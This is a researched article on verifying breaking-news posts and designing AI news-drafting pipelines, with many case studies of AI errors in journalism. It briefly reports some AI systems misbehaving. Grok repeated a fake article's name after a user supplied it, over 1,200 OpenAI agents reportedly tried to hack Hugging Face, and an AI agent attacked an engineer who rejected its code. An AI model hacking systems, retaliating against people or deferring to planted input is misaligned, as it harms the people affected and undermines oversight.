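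The last step, which matters most for an AI draft, is to work out what the person could have seen. Wardle's questions for the uploader are where they stood, what was in view and what they filmed with. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recommends two more: "How do you know that?" and "How else do you know that?" Someone on the footbridge can vouch for a bang and a column of smoke, but they cannot know that a bomb caused it, or that two people died unless they saw the bodies. If their post includes all of that, the model will receive it as a single block of text, with nothing to mark the deaths as less certain than the smoke. The editor should therefore pass on only what the witness could have observed, along with the time and place. Software cannot reliably make this selection from the post alone, because the post usually doesn't include enough information about what the witness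 could see.

First Draft's guide marks each answer in traffic-light colours, since an editor can rarely be certain about everything. Wardle likewise calls verification a process that ends in an editorial decision. The draft has to reflect those grades too. If the editor thinks the location is certain and the time only probable, but pastes in only the post, the model's input won't include that distinction.

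These checks are hard to fit into three minutes, but the editor does not have to repeat them forty-one times, because one checked video is more useful than forty unchecked posts.

### Why forty posts can count as one

The numbers in this example are invented. Before reading any posts, an editor thinks there is a 20% chance that the smoke came from an explosion. A witness is three times as likely to report an explosion if there was one as if there was not, so each independent witness post reporting one triples the odds.

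Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. After n independent posts,

odds = 0.25 × 3ⁿ, and probability = odds / (1 + odds).

| What the editor has | Odds | Probability of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| No posts | 0.25 | 20% |
| One post | 0.75 | 43% |
| Three independent posts | 6.75 | 87% |
| Three copies of one post | 0.75 | 43% |

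Copies leave the figure at 43% because, once the original is online, strangers elsewhere in the country are about as likely to repost it whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio for each copy is therefore close to one, so multiplying by it barely changes the odds. An editor who mistook ten copies for ten witnesses would arrive at more than 99.9%, with no more evidence than a single post provides.

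Real posts often fall somewhere in between. Two people may both have heard the bang but chosen the word "explosion" after reading it in the same early post. Their accounts are independent evidence of the noise but not of its cause. An editor can look for signs of this, such as identical wording, the same spelling mistake or a video shot from the same angle. Amnesty International's checklist, which Advocacy Assembly reproduces, lists corroborating evidence and originality as separate checks. An original video can still be the only evidence of an event.

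Monitoring software can push an editor the other way. Part of Tracer's newsworthiness score came from the number of tweets in a cluster, calculated as log(size)/log(500), so a cluster of three tweets scores 0.18 for public attention and one of forty scores 0.59. This is a reasonable way to measure interest, but an editor who sees a story climb the list may take the rise as growing confirmation. Tracer did remove repeated retweets from the view it gave journalists and tried to find the earliest tweet about an event. Software can do this tracing quickly, but it will miss someone who heard the rumour by phone and posted it in their own words.

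Exposing a fake removes one piece of evidence but doesn't prove that nothing happened. During the Iran war, someone generated a video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa, but EBU's *AI on the frontlines* points out that a strike really had hit a terminal at Dubai airport.

### An invented hero at Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. Video showed a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, taking a gun from one of them. That night an article on a website called The Daily credited this to "Edward Crabtree", a fictitious 43-year-old IT professional.

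The article would have failed most of the checks above. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, found that the article put the attack at 2:47pm on Saturday, although the attack began at 6:40pm on Sunday. In the article, the bystander pinned the gunman to the ground, but in the video the gunman walks away. Someone had registered the site that same day, and according to Indicator, its domain imitated a real outlet, The Daily Aus.

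Even so, the false name reached an AI system within hours. Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) dates the article's first appearance on X to 9:46pm and the first reply about Crabtree from Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to 12:25am. According to Information Age, Grok gave the right name when a user asked who the hero was, but switched to Crabtree after a second user gave it the contents of the fake article. It later labelled the story AI-generated fake news, yet was still repeating the name at 4am.

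Most of the errors in those replies came from the input article, which included the name, the job, the pinning and a hospital visit by the prime minister. Two AI detectors flagged the article as probably machine-written, so a model may have produced the false claims as well as repeated them.

Grok also misjudged its sources. In a reply quoted by the fact-checking site Misbar, it attributed the name to The Daily Aus, the real outlet, and to "corrections" on X. It had treated one invented article as a newspaper report and a set of confirmations, which is the mistake in the table above. Some other errors seem to have been Grok's own, such as identifying al Ahmed as a hostage of Hamas. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* reports that Grok cited the man's family and CNN as having confirmed one mistaken identification.

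Two sources could confirm al Ahmed's identity without relying on viral posts on X. His cousin talked to the Sydney Morning Herald, and the premier of New South Wales visited him in hospital and shared a photo, as DW reported.

Grok is a public chatbot, not a newsroom drafting tool, and the Startup Daily writer doubted that its false replies had spread very far. But an editor who pastes unchecked posts into a model is unintentionally doing the same thing as that second user.

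### Altered images from Minneapolis

In January 2026, federal agents shot and killed two people in Minneapolis, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Soon after each shooting, AI-altered images circulated alongside genuine video.

The agent who shot Good wore a mask. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) recounts that users on X asked Grok to remove it, and the resulting face spread together with the name Steve Grove. The video was real, but Grok had made up the face, because the footage did not show what was under the mask. The origin of the name is less clear, but Gizmodo suspected that people had run the synthetic face through facial recognition and got a false match. At least two men named Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune and the owner of a gun shop in Missouri, became targets of public anger. The Springfield Daily Citizen, a local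 news outlet, settled the matter better than any image tool could have by interviewing the shop owner, who said that he was not in Minnesota, did not work for ICE and had 20 inches of hair.

After Alex Pretti's death, the cable channel MS NOW, the Daily Mail and International Business Times all ran a portrait of him that someone had sharpened with an AI model, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). The model had broadened his shoulders, darkened his skin and garbled the lettering on his shirt. The original was a poor-quality official portrait from the government department where he worked as a nurse. MS NOW told Snopes that it had used the picture without knowing it had been altered.

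A second image could have done more damage to a written story. Goldhamer and Chopra (2026) report in *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* that someone used AI to enhance a grainy frame from the video of the shooting, and that some users then claimed Pretti was holding a weapon. The verified footage shows a phone. A senator displayed the enhanced frame in the Senate, although one of the agents in it had no head. If an editor gave a drafting model that frame, or posts describing it, the draft could report an armed man even if the model added nothing, because a different model had already introduced the error.

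### Fakes from trusted suppliers

The Iran war showed that fakes can also arrive through professional channels. In early March 2026 ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 Iran-related photos from its database on suspicion that some were AI-manipulated. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) traces the photos to SalamPix, an Iranian agency that had supplied the French agency Abaca Press. Abaca distributed them to other agencies, through which they reached RTL in the Netherlands, Der Spiegel and DW, where Baig and Kietzmann work. A forensics company examined five suspicious images for Der Spiegel and found signs of AI in four, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI*.

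Every outlet had received its pictures from a supplier it knew. Kaptur explains that each agency in such a chain vouches for the one before, and that each is supposed to check the image before passing it on. A picture in three agencies' databases may therefore look as if it has been checked three times when everyone has relied on the first link in the chain. German law generally allows outlets to rely on what agencies deliver. A practical reason for this is the number of images. DW has received about 140,000 from agencies each day since the start of 2026, and one person would need almost 39 hours to look at each for a second.

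Captions make this a problem for text as well. One SalamPix image had a caption about Iranian security forces opening fire on demonstrators on 8 January 2026. A model drafting from agency material could turn that caption into a sentence about a shooting, attributed to a reputable agency. The crackdown on protesters was real, but the picture was not evidence of that particular scene.

A trusted individual can mislead in the same way. On 5 March 2026 the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf ran a story, with a selfie of "Tamara Harema" in Dubai, saying that she was renting an Airbus to take Dutch people home from Oman. PetaPixel's *Dutch Newspaper Ran AI Photo of Woman Reportedly Fleeing Dubai* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bellingcat, which found signs of AI in the photo and no such aircraft flying from Muscat to the Netherlands on the days she mentioned. A reporter had got the story from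 what the paper called a "long-standing source". The source insisted that he knew the woman but stopped responding when Bellingcat asked for her details.

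## Turning posts into a draft

An editor who has checked a few posts can paste them into a language model and ask for four paragraphs. This takes seconds, but if the draft gives the wrong number of injured people, the editor can't easily tell whether the model misread a post, merged two accounts or made up the number. Newsrooms can avoid this problem by splitting the work into steps, each with an output that a person can inspect. The table shows one set of steps for the station story. Real systems combine or skip some steps.

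| Step | Input | Output | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect posts | Listed accounts and search results | Posts with author, time and link | The time belongs to a repost, not the original |
| Remove duplicates | All collected posts | One entry per original, with its copies attached | A cropped copy of the video stays in as a second witness |
| Group by event | Distinct posts | One group per event | The smoke and a car fire two streets away become one event |
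| Extract claims | One group of posts | Separate claims, each with source and time | "Two dead??" becomes "two dead" |
| Choose what to include | List of claims | Shorter list, most important first | The most repeated claim goes to the top |
| Write | Chosen claims | Headline and paragraphs | The draft adds a police cordon |
| Run automated checks | Draft, claims and posts | Draft with warnings, or no draft | A false claim passes because the draft matches the post |
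| Pass to an editor | Draft, warnings and sources | Decision to publish, change or reject | The editor reads the prose and skips the sources |

Errors carry over from one step to the next. If the extraction step drops the question marks from "two dead??", the writing step cannot restore them, and a check that compares the draft only with the list of claims will miss the error. The automated checks in the table therefore also need the original posts.

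Merging can also destroy information. *TimelineAgent* (2026) builds timelines from many documents by merging mentions of the same action and keeping all other events as separate entries. In a breaking story, the same method might merge "two people hurt" with "two people dead", since they share a place, a time and a number. If a merged entry keeps every source and its exact wording, an editor can split it again.

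Software can help choose what to include. Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis* describes how a drafting tool at the British publisher Reach processed a 35-page planning document about knocking down a mill. A line on page 33 mentioned that a café would go too. The tool wrote ten paragraphs and put the café at the top, where a good local reporter would probably have put it. Reach published the story on Facebook, and its content chief said the woman who runs the café found out that way, so apparently nobody had called her first.

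### The Mediahuis trial

Ana Jakimovska, head of AI strategy at Mediahuis, presented a chain like this at a conference in London on 12 February 2026. Mediahuis publishes about 25 titles in five European countries. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* reported that the aim was to free the group's 2,000 journalists for "signature journalism", such as interviews and community reporting. *Media belga testa IA em notícias de “primeira linha”* (2026), from the Portuguese business site ECO, explains "first-line" news as breaking news and briefs.

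The chain starts from a database of sources that Mediahuis was building. Examples included the news agencies AFP, Reuters and Belga, the Flemish Parliament, the European Commission, the charity Oxfam and the university KU Leuven, as well as the social-media accounts of the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, and the party chairman Conner Rousseau. A politician's account is good evidence of what the politician said but much weaker evidence that it is true, and a draft has to make that distinction clear.

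Each title has a commissioning agent that selects stories that suit its readers or have public value. A writing agent produces the text, and a multimedia agent finds pictures. A legal agent and a fact-checking agent then examine the story and flag any concerns. The slide also showed an editing step. After that, a person reviews the story and publishes it. ECO adds that people get involved earlier, during the legal and factual checks, if one of those agents raises an alert. Another agent monitors public debate about the story and sends an editor an outline for an opinion piece if opinions diverge sharply.

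This outline has no separate step for removing duplicates, which could matter even with reputable sources. The list included both Belga and the broadcaster VRT, and if VRT repeats a Belga report, the database will hold two entries that come from one source.

It is not clear how much of this Mediahuis had tested by February. Jakimovska spoke of "very encouraging results" but published no number of stories, error rate or time saved, and Tobitt's report describes the work variously as an experiment, a plan and a proposal. *De redactie van het AD laat AI dagelijks honderden nieuwsberichten schrijven*, from the Dutch media newsletter elger.fm, reports that the announcement drew enough questions for the editors of De Telegraaf, a Mediahuis title, to issue a statement saying that journalism is mainly human work. By the middle of 2026 the company was still exploring how, and how far, to automate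 first-line news. Carter, in *From experimentation to adoption*, an interview with Jakimovska a year into her job, reports that Mediahuis limits AI-made content to first-line news, always with strict human oversight, but the interview gives no results either.

Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, pointed out in April that Mediahuis assigns no reporter to these stories. This may not matter much for a parliamentary vote, because the official record is in the database. But in the station story, it would mean that the draft could contain only what someone had already posted or published, unless the final editor made a phone call.

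The rival Dutch paper AD has more experience with a simpler system. For about two years its editors have used a language model to rewrite press releases as short regional stories, on subjects such as road closures and prize ceremonies. The editors choose the releases and check each draft beside the original. The head of the desk told elger.fm that it was important for the model to use only the supplied text and never search for more. AD considers the risk of hallucination too high to use a language model for weather reports or for power cuts, about the closest its automation gets to breaking news. For both, it still uses fill-in templates and publishes the results without an editor.

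### Faster chains, fewer people

Some small publishers have built their whole operation around agents. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026), an article in Arabic, summarises Reuters Institute interviews with five of them. The American site RuntimeWire, founded in May 2026 by the technologist Ryan Merket, broke a story about more than 1,200 OpenAI agents that had tried to hack the AI platform Hugging Face. Merket found the admission in the transcript of a talk at the Black Hat security conference and put it into his system, which checked the speakers' identities against official documents and records of earlier incidents. He decided to publish, and the first version appeared after about six minutes, some three hours ahead of Wired.

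Merket attributes the speed to having set up the research, checking and drafting before the news arrived. His system also worked from an excellent source, a transcript of company staff describing their own incident, and a person had already spotted the news in it. Matching that six-minute time with forty posts by strangers would be much harder.

Ezra Eeman, who leads work on AI at the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, had been more sceptical that spring. In *AI at work* (Gupta, 2026), he calls real autonomy "still very much an illusion" and says many tools add prompting and checking to a journalist's work instead of removing steps. RuntimeWire does not really contradict this, because Merket found the story, set the rules and approved the text.

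No person reads the stories on Redazione Zero, an Italian site run by the developer Emilio Salmeri, before they appear. Two agents, one using an Anthropic model and the other an OpenAI model, collect news separately each morning. Other automated systems verify the stories and can block them. Salmeri's rules ban crime and court stories and medical advice, and normally require two independent sources. These rules exclude much of the breaking news that could do the most harm, and the site's morning schedule also gives it more time to wait for a second source.

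### Making a draft easy to check

Whatever produces the draft, the editor's job depends heavily on what comes with it. In the station example, the chain could give the editor a list like this one, which is also invented:

| Claim | Source | Time | How the source knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke above the station | Witness on the footbridge, with video | 14:02 | Saw it |
| Two people dead | Post by a stranger | 14:06 | A friend told him |
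| One person taken to hospital | Ambulance service | 14:19 | Its crew drove the patient |
| Three people under treatment | Hospital | 14:24 | Its staff are treating them |

Every sentence in the draft should link to the rows it came from, and each row to a saved copy of the post or statement, since people delete posts. The editor can then check a sentence in one click, and if no row mentions a cordon, a sentence about one will have nothing to link to. Having software carry the links over from the list is safer than asking the model to add them afterwards, because a model can attach a real link to a sentence that the source doesn't support. Finding the source of a finished sentence is difficult enough to be its own research problem. *Where did you get that?* (2025) studies it with data that imitate the work of an analyst at FEMA, the US disaster agency, reporting on an ongoing fire or flood.

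Software should also copy the quotes. The model can write a placeholder such as "quote 3", and an ordinary program can replace it with the exact words from the source, so the model can't change them. A translated quote needs the original beside it, because the translation is new wording.

A case at Mediahuis, separate from the trial, shows the danger. In March 2026 the company suspended Peter Vandermeersch, its fellow for journalism and society and a former editor-in-chief of NRC, after he published newsletters containing invented quotes. He had summarised reports with AI tools and written the newsletters from the summaries, trusting that they were correct. ANP's *Peter Vandermeersch op non-actief na gebruik verzonnen AI-citaten* reports that he admitted putting words in people's mouths, and that he said some of the quotes were his own interpretation of what they meant. Having software copy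 the quotes would have helped only if it had copied them from the original reports, because copying from a faulty summary would have kept the errors.

Each claim needs to keep its times until the editor has finished. The chain should store the time of the event separately from the time of the post, since someone may write at 14:40 about what they saw at 14:05. Preferring the newest claim is risky, because a post at 14:30 may repeat a rumour from 14:06.

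When sources disagree, the draft should give each version with its source and time. The ambulance service reported one patient and the hospital reported three. An average of two would match neither report, and "several" would hide the disagreement from the editor. Both figures could be right, since some people may have reached the hospital by taxi. With both figures in the draft, the editor knows what to ask when calling the hospital.

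Finally, the system needs to be able to leave things out, or to produce no draft at all. *OPOR-Bench* (2025), which tests models on writing crisis reports from news articles and X posts, instead uses a prompt that asks for a 100–150-word summary covering the type of crisis, the place, the cause, the impact and the time. That is reasonable once the facts are known, but at 14:07 nobody knows the cause of the smoke, and a model asked for a cause may well make one up. An instruction for breaking news should allow "not known" for every item and set no minimum length. It should also stop the process if no checked source supports the main claim.

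The Croatian local-news site Moj Kraj monitors more than 2,000 sources, including municipal websites and utility notices, and produces about 100 drafts a day. Only 20 to 30 pass its automated tests and are published, according to the Russian newspaper Vzglyad's *Автономные ИИ-редакции вышли на рынок новостей* (2026). This shows that a publisher can afford to discard most drafts when they cost almost nothing to make. The figures don't show how accurate the tests are, because some rejected drafts may have been sound and some published ones may be wrong.

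Opy Morales, who directs AI strategy at the Spanish-language news site Infobae, told Aspen Digital that the workflow around a model solves hallucination more than the model itself does. Infobae makes every source traceable and has an editor review every draft. He gave no error figures, but his argument is sensible because all the measures above work with any model.

### How one model checks another

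The first automated checks can use an ordinary program instead of a second model. The program can check that every number, name and quotation in the draft also appears in the sources, and it will reliably catch an invented quote. But it cannot detect that "the line has reopened" contradicts "trains remain suspended", and it may flag "three" when the source has "3".

A second model can handle such differences in wording. Usually, the software splits the draft into single claims and retrieves the source passages most likely to be relevant to each. The second model then judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do not mention it. For the claim "police have cordoned off the station", it should find that no passage mentions a cordon. The system marks unsupported claims for the editor or blocks the draft. Checking is easier than writing the draft because the second model only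 has to compare two short texts.

The writer and the checker can miss the same error. The clearest reason is that they share inputs. If a post falsely reports two deaths and the draft repeats it, a checker with the same posts will find the claim fully supported. Adding more checkers with the same posts does not help, because none of them has the information that would expose the error.

Similar models can also share blind spots. Developers train them on much of the same web text, so a detail that seems natural to one is likely to seem natural to another, and two copies of the same model have even more in common. Suppose that each checker misses a share *m* of the additions, and that the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is then

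m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error only 4% of the time. That rises to 12% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and to 20% if the correlation is perfect, in which case the second checker adds nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why a newsroom should not simply multiply two error rates. Using models from two companies, as Redazione Zero does to collect its news, may lower the correlation but is unlikely to remove it.

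The best remedy is to give the checker something the writer did not have, such as the police website or a reporter's notes from a phone call. Reuters had a related idea. In October 2025, its newsroom AI editor, Rob Lang, said the newsroom was not using AI for fact-checking because models have trouble separating reliable information from the "crap" web content in their training data. Digiday's *Inside Reuters’ agentic AI video experiment* reports that the agency was building a searchable archive of its own journalism. Software would retrieve relevant articles and add them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lang thought this could give the model reliable enough material to do some fact-checking, although the first version contained only the Reuters style guide.

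He did not apply the same caution to drafting. Reuters already had a tool in its publishing system that could combine a press release and an interview transcript into a first draft. The agency seems to have considered it safer for a journalist to correct a machine's draft than to rely on a machine to determine what is true.

Reuters has not announced a change of position on fact-checking since. In October 2026 its executive editor, Nick Tattersall, described tools that suggest headlines and extract newsworthy facts from source material. He did not list AI fact-checking among these tools, and he said that journalists make the final decision on publication. Reuters now also lets its customers' agents search its archive and live reports. The archive can help a checker confirm a minister's title or the date of an earlier accident. It has nothing about smoke that appeared five minutes ago, though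 the live reports might.

### Research on summarising crises

The closest research to this kind of drafting was designed for emergency responders. In CrisisFACTS, a pair of evaluations held in 2022 and 2023, systems had to turn several online streams about a disaster into a daily list of important facts. McCreadie and Buntain, in *CrisisFACTS*, explain that an earlier series, from 2018 to 2021, used only Twitter and sorted tweets by type of information without looking at what they reported. It also did not measure repetition.

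The 2022 edition covered eight events, including wildfires, hurricanes and a flood. *DQNC2S* (2024), which describes a summariser for the task, reports that the Hurricane Florence data included 180,286 timestamped texts from 15 days and 51 queries about what responders would want to know. The streams combined tweets, Reddit messages, Facebook posts and news, although most teams left out Facebook because of restrictions on its data.

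The main measure, comprehensiveness, is a form of recall. If human assessors have identified 200 facts about an event and a summary contains 30 of them, it scores 15%. A second measure, redundancy, measures how much a summary repeats itself. Pereira et al. (2023) ran the 2022 data through a system that searched for relevant texts and summarised them with GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. The system scored highest for comprehensiveness in the manual assessment, but its summaries were highly repetitive.

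The 2023 edition had ten events. *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024) reports that a system using a Llama model averaged 15.99% on comprehensiveness, against an average of 7.83% across the evaluation. Its scores ranged from 9.56% to 20.32% depending on the event. In *Crisis2Sum*, a 2024 study of open models on disaster reports, Seeberger et al. also found improvements over simpler methods in automatic tests.

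The measure behind the 16% score counts facts a summary left out, not errors in what it included, and a four-paragraph story leaves out most facts on purpose. The score may also be too high. Buntain, Hughes and colleagues explain in *CrisisFACTS 2023-Overview Paper* that the 2023 assessors identified facts from the systems' pooled output, so a fact that every system missed could not count against any of them. The models are now old, and these figures don't show what a current one can do.

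A claim found in a stream of posts also has to be verified. *MTLTS* (2021), which predates the current models, combined a program that judged whether crisis tweets were credible with one that chose tweets for a summary. In one test, using the credibility judgements to rank the tweets raised the share of verified tweets in the summaries by 11.9% overall. This result supports verifying posts before writing the draft, at least when reliable labels exist to train the verifier.

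Newer tests use stronger models, but they can be harder to interpret. *SoMe* (2025) tested whether agents could summarise events from social-media posts, using 200 trending topics collected from late November 2024 to early January 2025. GPT-4o wrote the reference summaries using web search, and people pointed out inaccuracies and had it try again until 154 usable summaries remained. A system therefore does well if it matches what GPT-4o wrote with access to the wider web, which is little evidence of how well it can handle the contradictory posts from the first ten minutes of a breaking story.

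*TimelineReasoner* (May 2026) builds checking into the search. A model looks for gaps in the timeline and sends out narrower queries, while a supervising module checks for missing information and inconsistent times. For the station, such a system might detect that the timeline has nothing on injuries and search for that. This would help if the ambulance service had just published a statement. Otherwise, the search might return only the stranger's post about two deaths. *TimelineAgent*, from October, has a separate category for "source and credibility" in its crisis timelines. Those timelines come from an annotated collection of news articles, which journalists had already reported and edited.

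## Errors that AI drafts introduce

A model can write a false story from posts that are all true. It may give a suspect someone else's job title, turn a summary into a quotation, or present an open question as fact by leaving out the word "whether". A model can also faithfully repeat false source material, which is a separate problem. When the model introduces the error, the editor usually already has the post or statement that shows the error.

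*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) lists substituted names, invented quotations, distorted causes and inconsistent times as faults of AI news summaries. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) compiled from chatbot answers, has 38 finer categories of error. The table groups the errors most relevant to a draft made from posts into seven kinds, with invented examples from the station story.

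| Error | Source material | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | A passenger guesses that it was a bomb | A firefighter says it was a bomb |
| Invented or altered quote | "There was a bang and then smoke" | "It was a deafening explosion" |
| Merged or invented event | Staff evacuate a different station | Staff evacuate this station |
| Wrong credit among outlets | A local paper reports the closure | The BBC reports the closure |
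| Old fact presented as current | Trains stopped at 14:10 and restarted at 14:50 | Trains remain suspended |
| Combined counts | One patient in an ambulance, three in hospital | Four people injured |
| Lost qualifier | Police are investigating whether there was an explosion | Police are investigating an explosion |

Newsroom cases illustrate the first four kinds of error, but only one, at the local-news site Hoodline, involved a full AI draft. Reporters at Ars Technica and the New York Times used AI for research, and a reporter at Taiwan's Liberty Times used it for transcription. The writer of the newsletter One Sheet denies that AI caused his errors. The best examples of the last three kinds come mostly from chatbots that answered questions about the news.

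Some faults are obvious to anyone who reads the text. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, includes an April 2026 article on the site Space Daily that opens with the sentence "Now I have all the verified sources I need." The errors below are harder to see because they look like ordinary news copy.

### The prosecutor accused of murder

In October 2024 Hoodline San Jose reported that the district attorney of San Mateo County, California, faced a murder charge. In reality his office was prosecuting another man. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* (2024) passes on an explanation that a user of the social network Bluesky worked out. The error probably developed like this:

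1. The district attorney's office posted about the case on X. The account's name was "San Mateo County District Attorney", and the post began with the defendant's name.
2. Hoodline's software passed the account name and the post to the model as continuous text, which put the office's name directly in front of the defendant's.
3. American news style puts a job title in the same position, as in "District Attorney Stephen Wagstaffe", the real holder of the job. The model took the two names for one person and his title.
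4. It wrote an opening sentence in which the district attorney, under the defendant's name and age, was going to trial for murder. The headline made the same claim.
5. The rest of the article described the real case, including the investigation by the district attorney's office and the East Palo Alto police.

Steps 2 and 3 are inferences, since Hoodline's input isn't public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 825* describes the source as a press release instead of a post. Hoodline's article credited an official X account, which supports Techdirt's version. But a press release with the office's name printed above the first line could have caused the same confusion.

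A program that checks for unsupported names would have passed this draft, because the source contained both the title and the name. The model combined them incorrectly. Sending the model separate fields labelled "account" and "text" would make this mistake much less likely.

An editor had good reason to stop and check the article, because it credited the district attorney's own office with announcing that its chief was going to trial and never mentioned a conflict of interest. Techdirt's writer, who lives in the county, expected to read that another prosecutor had taken over the case. A search for the district attorney's name would have shown within seconds whether the report was true.

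AI can also credit a famous person with something a lesser-known person said. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated chatbot answers, reports that ChatGPT credited President Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The article ChatGPT cited correctly attributed the remark to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister. Zelensky appears in far more news about Ukraine than she does, which probably made ChatGPT more likely to produce his name. Editors therefore have reason to check the source of a draft's most striking quote when it is attributed to the best-known person in the story.

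### Quotations that nobody said

Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact, but a language model generates those words the same way it generates the rest of the text. It can therefore put its own summary of a speech in quotation marks, and the result will look like any other quote.

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* recounts that he had rejected code from an AI agent, which then produced an attack on him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the story attributed to him. Two days later the site replaced the story with an *Editor's Note* (2026), in which it admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

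Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* quotes a statement in which Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, took full responsibility. He said he was working from bed with a fever when he tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, that was supposed to extract passages word for word from source material. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and during that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for the original. He said that he and his colleague had written the article's text themselves.

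The first tool was meant to get exact quotes, so Edwards had reason to expect exact words in his notes. By the time he wrote the story, nothing in the notes marked the words as a paraphrase.

The New York Times made a similar mistake two months later. On 14 April its Canada bureau chief quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that politicians who switched parties were "turncoats". Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the quote also ran in print on page A7. The Times corrected the article on 1 May. According to the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and "rendered" the summary "as a quotation", and the reporter should have checked it. The corrected article quotes a different speech, from April, in which he did not call those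 politicians "turncoats".

A reader caught the problem within a day. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a copy of an article from the Canadian magazine The Walrus, describes how a woman named Iris looked up Poilievre's March speeches, could not find the quote and asked the bureau chief on Bluesky where it came from. The Times took another 16 days to correct the article. An editor could have run the same search before publication, since a party leader's speeches are easy to find. In breaking news, an editor can search the saved post or the recording for a few of the quoted words. If they aren't there, the editor has to cut the quote, even if it accurately states the person's opinion.

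Altered quotes are harder to spot than invented ones because the person did say something similar. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, the AI search service Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The BBC article it cited quoted her as saying they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity's version is more formal and less angry. A quote that sounds like the paragraph around it is worth checking, especially if it comes from someone like a frightened passenger, though real statements from press offices often sound like that too.

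The EBU found significant problems with quotes in 12% of the 1,053 answers that included quotes. The rate ranged from 4% for Microsoft's Copilot, which quoted least often, to 20% for Google's Gemini.

### A confrontation that never happened

On 12 April 2026 the Liberty Times reported that Yang Chih-yu, a possible Kuomintang candidate for Taipei city council, had publicly confronted a candidate from another party, Hsu Fu, at a campaign event. No such confrontation took place. Lingua Sinica's *Taking Liberties with AI* reports that the journalist was covering two events at once that morning. She uploaded audio from a colleague to an AI tool and filed her story without listening to the recording again.

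It isn't clear how the tool produced the scene. The reporter said she had asked only for a transcript. Hsu suspected that she had given the tool recordings of both events together and had perhaps asked it for conflict. If the tool did receive the recordings together, it could have placed the two sets of speakers in one room. A generative model can also fill unclear audio with likely words, and an argument between rival candidates is likely in a campaign story. Both explanations are guesses, but a drafting system could likewise merge posts from two nearby incidents.

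A public argument between two candidates should leave other evidence. Someone would probably have filmed it, and the colleague who supplied the audio might have known about it. A reporter who looked for the start of the argument in the recording to check the exact words would have found nothing. For a draft made from posts, the editor can check whether any single post shows the two people, or the two events, in the same place.

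A model can also connect two real events wrongly. In Britain, a court quashed Peter Sullivan's murder conviction after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT wrote, in an answer to the BBC, that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation "following his exoneration". According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way. The answer made it look as if the police had waited for the verdict. The BBC journalist who rated it called it materially unfair to the force and expected it to lead to an editorial complaint.

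Words such as "after", "following" and "amid" are common in breaking news and worth checking, because they can imply a cause while seeming only to give a time. If a draft says that police evacuated a station "after" reports of an explosion, an editor needs to confirm that the reports came first and that they prompted the evacuation.

### Credit for the wrong outlet

One Sheet is a paid newsletter from the media-news site Mediaite that condenses other newsletters about the media business. Semafor found that One Sheet repeatedly credited information to the wrong outlet in its first four months. One item credited Politico's Dasha Burns with noticing that a Fox News host had called for the border official Tom Homan to go to Minneapolis, when CNN's Brian Stelter had made that observation. The item also credited Stelter with pointing out that another Fox host's criticism had influenced Donald Trump,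 but that came from the Washington Post.

The newsletter also credited a Press Gazette statistic to Nieman Lab. In another issue, it applied Stelter's comment about the difference between "internet whispers and investigative reports" to a story about a sports reporter, though the comment was about coverage of the congressman Eric Swalwell. The news company Status complained twice that One Sheet had attributed false quotes to it.

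The author, Colby Hall, told Semafor that he used AI in a "limited way", mainly to help with copy and organisation, and that the ideas and summaries were his own. He kept dozens of newsletters in a spreadsheet with columns for source, writer, topic, angle, summary and takeaway, and said the errors began when he entered the data. He said one of the false Status quotes was his own misreading, which he had written in his notes as if it were the published text. Mediaite suspended him pending an investigation and reported that he blamed sloppiness, not AI.

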